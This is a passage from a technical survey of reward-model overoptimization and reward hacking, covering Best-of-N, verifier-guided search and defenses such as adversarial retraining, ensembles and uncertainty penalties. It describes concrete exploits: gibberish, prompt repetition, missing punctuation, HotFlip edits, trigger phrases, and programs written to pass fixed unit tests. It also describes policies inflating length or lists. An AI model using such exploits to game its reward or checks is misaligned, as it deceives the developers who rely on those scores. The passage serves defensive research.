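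A low divergence is weak evidence of safety. In the opening example, raising the share of bad responses from 0.1% to 23% requires a divergence of only about 1 nat, well below the formula's limit of 4.5 at N = 256. A more useful limit is that Best-of-N can't make any kind of response more than N times as likely as it was under the policy, so selection seldom exposes errors much rarer than one in N samples.

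### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure in detail how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then selected responses with the smaller models and measured true quality with the 6-billion-parameter model.

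For Best-of-N, the gain in true quality followed the curve

d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The decline can be slow, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, but quality would not fall back to its starting level until about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

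Gao and colleagues attribute most of this decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not produce the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of a high score's advantage is real on average, so stronger selection still improves quality, though only half as much as it raises the score.

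Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much more training data helps. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that the gain from selection can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing a divergence much above the logarithm of the amount of data therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

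They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward at any N grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 while the data grows 500-fold. A curve in log M fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns.

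A reward model's average error is also a poor guide to how it performs under strong selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far Best-of-N can fall short of a better policy. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other part grows as √(N · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary responses. The paper also constructs cases in which Best-of-N loses about that much.

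In the opening example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model overrates each bad response by 1 and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is then 0.001, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. But at N = 1,000, √(N · ε²) equals 1, the full range of the scores, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Beam search that discards the right path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions independently, without guidance from a scorer. Either a value function or a PRM guided the beam search. The policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, tested on GSM8K and MATH.

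At each step, the search generates eight continuations of each partial solution it has kept. It keeps the highest-scoring eighth of the candidates, so the number of partial solutions stays the same. The team varied this number, the beam size, from 1 to 32 and gave repeated sampling the same number of complete solutions. The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems.

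| MATH problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search was better with one solution but worse with 32, especially on hard or unfamiliar problems. On GSM8K it finished about 10 points behind with the value function and 5 behind with the PRM. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels explain the PRM's worse results on MATH. The comparison also favors guided search because it uses much more computation for the same number of solutions, writing eight candidate steps for each one it keeps.

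Repeated sampling catches up with guided search because each new solution is an independent attempt. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 34% of the time with eight attempts and 81% with 32. If guided search discards every promising path on 30% of problems, whatever the beam size, it can never solve more than 70%, although it may reach that level with far fewer solutions.

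The team also examined why searches failed when they used the value function with a beam size of 8 and 64 candidates per step. They classified a failure as a generation error if at some step no candidate could lead to the right answer, and as a selection error if some candidates could but the search kept none of them. Selection errors accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the policy and the problems.

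These shares depend on what counts as a promising candidate. The team had the policy complete each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted the candidate as promising if any completion reached the right answer. A candidate that succeeds once in 16 attempts counts as promising, even though a good value function should give it a low score. Some of the selection failures may therefore be difficult choices rather than clear errors by the scorer.

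On Level 5 problems missing from training, replacing the strict ranking with a weighted random choice raised the share of selection steps that kept a promising candidate by 11.2 percentage points. This was at the highest randomness setting, which nearly ignores the scores. One likely reason is that random choices preserve more variety than a ranking that repeatedly favors the same kind of mistake.

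All of these comparisons measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution is correct. They do not measure how often a user would get the right answer, because the correct solution still has to be picked out. Iyengar shows that the difference can be large. On MATH, samples from Llama 3 8B reached 98% coverage, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Repeated sampling's advantage at large budgets therefore matters most when a reliable check can recognize a correct solution. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give automatic theorem proving as a case where coverage and accuracy are the same.

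### Choosing how strongly to select

If true quality rises and then falls, a developer can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as optimizing past that peak while divergence from the policy is still rising.

Their main theorem concerns methods with a single setting for the strength of selection, such as N. It assumes that stronger selection always raises the odds of a higher score relative to a lower one, that the rate at which a score's log-probability changes with the setting increases with the score, and that the true reward is bounded and never negative. Under these assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection strengthens, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Although the theorem's title calls reward hacking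 inevitable, none occurs when quality rises steadily.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned score, plus the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless. This example satisfies every condition of the theorem, but Best-of-N returns a good response 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000, so average quality changes direction twice as N grows. For Best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the learned score rises.

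HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the peak, needs a sample of responses with both learned and true scores. It converts the learned scores to percentiles, and for Best-of-N it solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The left-hand side is the rate at which expected true reward changes with N, so it is zero at the peak.

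For example, suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile, except that the top 0.1% of responses are worthless. The expected quality with N samples is then N/(N + 1) × 0.999^(N+1). It peaks at 0.94 when N is 31, and falls to 0.77 at N = 256 and 0.37 at N = 1,000. HedgeTune would choose 31 if its sample accurately represented that top 0.1%. But a sample of 500 responses would contain none of these worthless responses 61% of the time, and HedgeTune would choose a much larger N.

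Iyengar also uses a small labeled sample to decide how to divide a computing budget between policies, samples and checks. In tests on new problems, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. This is good evidence that calibration works when the new problems resemble the sample.

Khalaf and colleagues also apply HedgeTune to two variants of Best-of-N. Soft Best-of-N picks one of the N samples at random, favoring those with higher scores, so a developer can weaken the selection without reducing N. Best-of-Poisson picks the highest-scoring sample, but the number of samples is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

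Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the ideal reweighting of complete responses, which would take a sum over every possible response to compute exactly. When scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, its divergence from the policy is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal distribution with the same average score. This advantage applies only to the learned score. In the opening example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 256 samples returns a bad response 23% of the time, the same as ordinary Best-of-N.

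The tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models about thirty times smaller, and a larger reward model supplied the true scores. When true quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak for all three methods. In an artificial test where the learned score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned Soft Best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N at about 50 samples or more. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting gave its scores no weight.

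### Pessimism and caution

Another approach is to distrust high scores where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues apply this idea in InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each response a probability proportional to

p(response) × max{0, (score − λ) / β}

where p(response) is its probability under the policy, β sets how cautious the method is, and the method calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This weight grows in a straight line with the score, while ordinary reweighting grows exponentially. Best-of-N also uses N to control both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Here β controls the strength, so extra samples only make the result closer to the intended distribution.

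In the example with the worthless top 0.1%, if scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, the method makes the highest-scoring responses about 14 times as likely as before. It returns a worthless one about 1.4% of the time. The expected quality is 0.94, the same as at Best-of-N's peak, but it stays there however many samples the system draws. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method does as well as any method can in the worst case, up to a constant factor. But the right β depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which a developer may not know.

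Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find that method too conservative in practice. They object that it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model scores them wrongly. Block co-wrote both papers, which gives the criticism some weight. Their own method, caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

Caution starts with the internal activations that a response produces at one layer of the reward model. A second, smaller network learns to predict these activations from typical responses, which the policy writes without anyone checking whether they are correct. The network should predict well for responses like those and badly for others. The system then selects the response with the highest value of

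score − λ · (prediction error)

where λ sets the size of the penalty and the prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual activations. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

The researchers tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B as the policy and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

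| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone at N = 512. The table shows a small drop from its peak accuracy, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the answers the reward model scored highest at N = 512 were almost always wrong, so giving its scores any weight lowered accuracy.

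Accuracy depended on what the network learned to predict. When it learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. More elaborate predictors fitted the activations more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the activations well for unfamiliar responses.

Some of the gain may come from choosing answers in the expected format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

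Any such penalty can also count against good answers, because they can be unusual too. Suppose an unexpected but correct proof has a score of 0.9 and a prediction error of 0.5, while a routine wrong answer has a score of 0.7 and an error of 0.1. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the system picks the wrong answer. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.75 and 0.67, and it picks the proof. But a smaller penalty also lets through more bad responses that the reward model overrates. The accuracy figures combine the wrong answers that the penalty avoids with the correct ones it rejects, so they don't show how often each happens. The problem is probably worst on tasks where the policy's typical answer is wrong.

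### Replacing the learned score with an exact check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the policy writes one valid proof in 1,000 attempts, sampling until the checker accepts one will take 1,000 attempts on average, and the accepted proof will be correct. Coverage and accuracy are the same in this case, and drawing more samples can only help.

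Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers, are exact only for those inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that under repeated sampling they can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. If the system picks at random among the samples that pass, Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct program as

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that one sample passes and a is the chance that it passes and is correct. This rises with N toward a/s, the share of passing samples that are correct, and no number of samples can take it higher.

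Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, a is 0.20 and s is 0.24, so the ceiling is 83%. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the ceiling is 17%, because most of the programs that pass are then wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in two sets of programming problems. They used each set's original tests to choose programs and a much larger collection of tests to decide which were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger collection. As a result, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

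The team also calculated the best number of samples when returning a wrong program carries a penalty. It was often below ten, even when the compute used for sampling was ignored. Easy problems tend to get a passing program within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For weak models and large penalties, the best number was sometimes zero.

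Even a perfect check covers only what it tests. The wrong programs that passed the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than the correct ones did. A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Neither tests nor proof checkers are available for most of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as giving tactful advice.

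### Whether the remedies would stop an attacker

No one appears to have tested HedgeTune, InferenceTimePessimism or caution against a deliberate attacker. Yu, Wu and Block suggest studying adversarial prompts in future work. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for a policy that actively manipulated its reward model.

HedgeTune would probably be the easiest to defeat because its setting depends on how often the policy makes the errors that fool the reward model. In the worked example, N = 31 is best when the worthless responses make up the top 0.1%. If an attacker found a prompt that raised their share to 5%, Best-of-N with N = 31 would return a worthless response 80% of the time, and InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 would return one 58% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism limits how much selection can multiply the policy's error rate, but when a prompt has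 already made errors common, even a small multiple makes the method likely to return one.

Caution might do better against strange text such as TOMPA's gibberish, which should produce large prediction errors. But TOMPA's attacker learns from whatever score it receives, so it could train on the penalized score instead. An attacker with white-box access could search for text that both scores highly and looks familiar. Short triggers such as "Thought process:" might not need that search, because ordinary answers often begin similarly.

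Unit tests are fixed, so an attacker who knows them can write a program that passes every one and misbehaves on other inputs. The tests will accept that program no matter how many honest samples compete with it. Proof checkers are much harder to fool because the validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote it or why. To get a false result accepted, an attacker would need to find a bug in the checker or change the statement to be proved.

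## Reward models retrained on attacks against them

When David Wu retrained KataGo on ring positions, the result of each game showed which evaluations were wrong. Chat responses have no such check, so before a developer can retrain a reward model on an attack, someone has to establish that the high-scoring response is bad, and human judgments are expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second scores low.

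### How Adv-RM finds attacks and trains on them

The attacker starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and learns by reinforcement learning. One option was to reward it for any disagreement between the two models, as long as the target's score stayed above a threshold T, the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. But both models might rate a response as good and differ only on how good. The final version therefore also pushes the second model's score down. The attacker's reward is

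R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant C is meant to be large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than passing it.

Suppose λ is 10, T is 0 and C is 25. A response with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −2 earns a reward of 21. A response that both models score at 1 earns −9. A response with R₁ = −0.5 earns −25.5, regardless of R₂. In that last case the reward still rises with R₁, so an attacker that has not yet fooled the target learns to raise R₁ first.

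The team tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the target. In a controlled test, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16% without this imbalance, and to zero without the threshold.

Disagreement between two reward models trained on the same preferences can serve as a proxy for error, because they learn to score familiar responses similarly but nothing in their training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. A large gap between their scores therefore suggests that a response is unusual, and a response very unlike the good examples in the training data is probably bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to rate quality. The correlation between their disagreement measure and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among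 ordinary ones. A large gap is therefore a useful sign of low quality, but small differences are almost useless for judging it.

The team therefore keeps only responses that pass the threshold and whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each one becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the preferred response is an ordinary one to the same prompt that the target scored above average. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and then trains a new attacker against it. Adding more pairs made later policies worse, possibly because the attacker's responses are too similar to one another.

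### Attack success before and after retraining

Bukharin and colleagues first attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the model gave the higher score to the response that a judge considered worse.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
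| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

The human figures come from only 50 responses per method, but they suggest the second reward model is sometimes wrong. For two of the targets, people judged only about four-fifths of the attacker's responses to be worse. Training pairs built from these responses would sometimes teach a reward model to reject an acceptable answer.

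The team applied the defense to smaller reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, not to these three models. Before retraining, the attack in the controlled test succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts, with four attempts allowed per prompt. The standard for success was strict, requiring the target's score to be above average and the 70B model's score to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. After two rounds of retraining, newly trained attackers no longer succeeded.

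This is a proper adaptive test, but each new attacker used the same method. Some adversaries trained against KataGo made no progress for long periods before they succeeded, so an attacker's failure in training is only moderate evidence of robustness.

Retraining did not reduce ordinary accuracy, as the score on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. It also made policy training more stable, and policies trained on the retrained reward model's scores stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the controlled test, the best quality they reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

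### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Adv-RM cannot find a bad response that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Shared errors also limit an older defense, which scores every response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine them:

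- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five models give response A scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give response B a 3. A has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3, because of one model's error. B has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. B also ranks higher if we subtract λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 0.5, A's score falls to −0.52 and B's stays at 3.

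Coste and colleagues tested the rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model to measure true quality. In Best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not lead to over-optimization, but using the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In policy training, ensembles prevented over-optimization only when combined with a small KL penalty.

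Experiments with human preference data gave less encouraging results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five base language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different base models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

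Reward models with the same base agreed more often and overrated the outputs that the others chose, so ensembles worked better when their models had different bases. In a test using Best-of-N to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared base and 90% for one with different bases. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors.

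In policy training, even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of exploitation. About half of the trained chat policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. One summarization policy doubled the length of its summaries. Another, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members score borderline responses differently but make the same mistakes on text far from their training data. If all five models in the earlier example gave A a 9, every rule would choose A.

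Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such an error. Five scores of 9 might mean that the response deserves a 9, or that it deserves a 2 and every model overrates it by 7. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Shared errors also limit the value of adding models. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean score's error is

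σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ) independent models. In one test, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent models. The true number of equivalent models may be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, whose random errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

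In a small Best-of-N test, the rule for combining reward models' scores made little difference. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. The best single reward model chose a correct answer for nine problems, and the mean of five models' scores did so for 12. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and using a more elaborate weighting each led to a correct choice for 13. The differences between these rules could easily be due to chance. The five-model mean chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

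*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against a frozen reward model and a detector to recognize the attacks from the model's internal activations. The detector then lowers the rewards of suspicious responses during policy training. The detector also helped suppress exploits in areas where it had not been trained. Since the method examines a single reward model instead of comparing several, it might catch errors that an ensemble shares, but only if the attacker finds them first.

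### Training on edited responses

A developer doesn't need a second reward model if people have already marked the worse of two responses. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edit the worse response until it scores higher than the better one. They study reward models together with retrievers and rerankers, which find and order documents for search engines, because all three score text.

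Three of their attacks on reward models make small edits over up to 512 steps, using a search that keeps the 16 most successful versions at each step. The first inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words at random. The second, HotFlip, uses white-box access to calculate which token replacements would raise the score most. The third takes plausible replacement words from a separate language model. The remaining attack, sentence injection, adds an unrelated sentence to the better response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

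The defenses use much weaker attacks during training. For random edits, HotFlip and injection, the training program changes each response once and adds the penalty

w · max(0, score of edited response − score of original)²

where w sets the strength of the defense. This penalizes the reward model only when an edit raises the score. Another defense makes small changes to the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, choosing changes that increase the model's training error. The combined defense uses all four methods. The team also tried training reward models to give paraphrases equal scores, but this helped little.

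The table gives attack success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training method | Random edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Vector changes | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
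| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on either random edits or HotFlip gives some protection against the other, but little against injected sentences. Training on injected sentences protects almost completely against them and slightly against edits, although the protection against edits largely disappears for retrievers and rerankers.

These attacks are adaptive because the searches started over against each defended model. However, the combined defense trained on three of the four attack types. Language-model swaps, the type left out, still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. This discouraging result is the study's best evidence about an unforeseen attack. The test assumes that the edited response is still the worse one. A replacement word could occasionally correct a mistake, but this probably explains few of the successes.

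A defense's apparent strength also depends on how much the attacker searches. Random edits beat one defended retriever 9% of the time with a 128-step search, and 78% of the time with a 512-step search that also tried more versions at each step.

The combined defense hardly changed ordinary accuracy. The average on two benchmarks went from 63.3% to 62.9% for the 3B reward model and from 66.9% to 67.8% for an 8B one.

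Training without attacks can sometimes provide similar resistance. Random edits beat a 3B Skywork model 57.3% of the time, slightly less often than they beat the model with the combined defense. Skywork trained it on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, no attacks. But the same attack beat Skywork's 1B and 8B models 86% and 84% of the time, so neither size nor a large dataset reliably makes a reward model robust.

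### Policies trained on the defended models

Tamber and colleagues then used their reward models to train Llama policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Policies of both sizes drifted less from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, when the reward model had the combined defense.

A policy may drift less because it exploited fewer errors or because it learned less. The team therefore had Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8B policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. At the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy trained with a moderately strong defense on 46.3% of prompts and the one trained without a defense on 42.6%. At the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are small but statistically significant.

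The defended reward model was also slightly more accurate, which could explain some of the improvement. But a stronger version of the defense gave the policy a similar advantage with a reward model almost exactly as accurate as the undefended one, so robustness probably contributed. The judge also preferred the policy trained without a defense over the original Llama model, so the experiment does not show that the defense prevented a collapse in quality.

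### Evidence from guided generation

Neither Bukharin and colleagues nor Tamber and colleagues tested their retrained reward models in guided generation. No one appears to have trained a new attacker against such a model while it was guiding a policy. Two other studies used retrained scorers for guided generation, but only on ordinary tasks.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* classifies responses as good or bad by which policy generated them. A policy trained on reversed preferences generates answers that should be bad, and the reward model's scores guide generation toward the ones that the reward model overrates. Similarly, a normal policy generates good answers that the reward model underrates. These examples add about 10% to the training data.

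In Best-of-16, the retrained reward model chose answers that Gemini rated as slightly less harmful. Its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops are about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. On average, the retrained model was also less affected when another language model added padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings to the responses. But this test used only fixed kinds of change, so it is much weaker than a new search for errors.

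Juneja and colleagues could label attacks on their process reward model (PRM) more easily because their mathematics problems had reference solutions. Their attacker rewrites a correct step, and a program checks whether the result is wrong by comparing it with the reference. The attacker scores 1 for an error the PRM accepts, 0 for an error the PRM catches, and −1 for leaving the step correct. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the attacker, with the earlier versions included so that the PRM does not forget old attacks.

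The paper's reported accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points comes from guided generation, in which the PRM chose among up to five candidates for each step. A simple average of the paper's benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The PRM still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their attacker had trouble writing such errors, which would have given the PRM few chances to learn to catch them.
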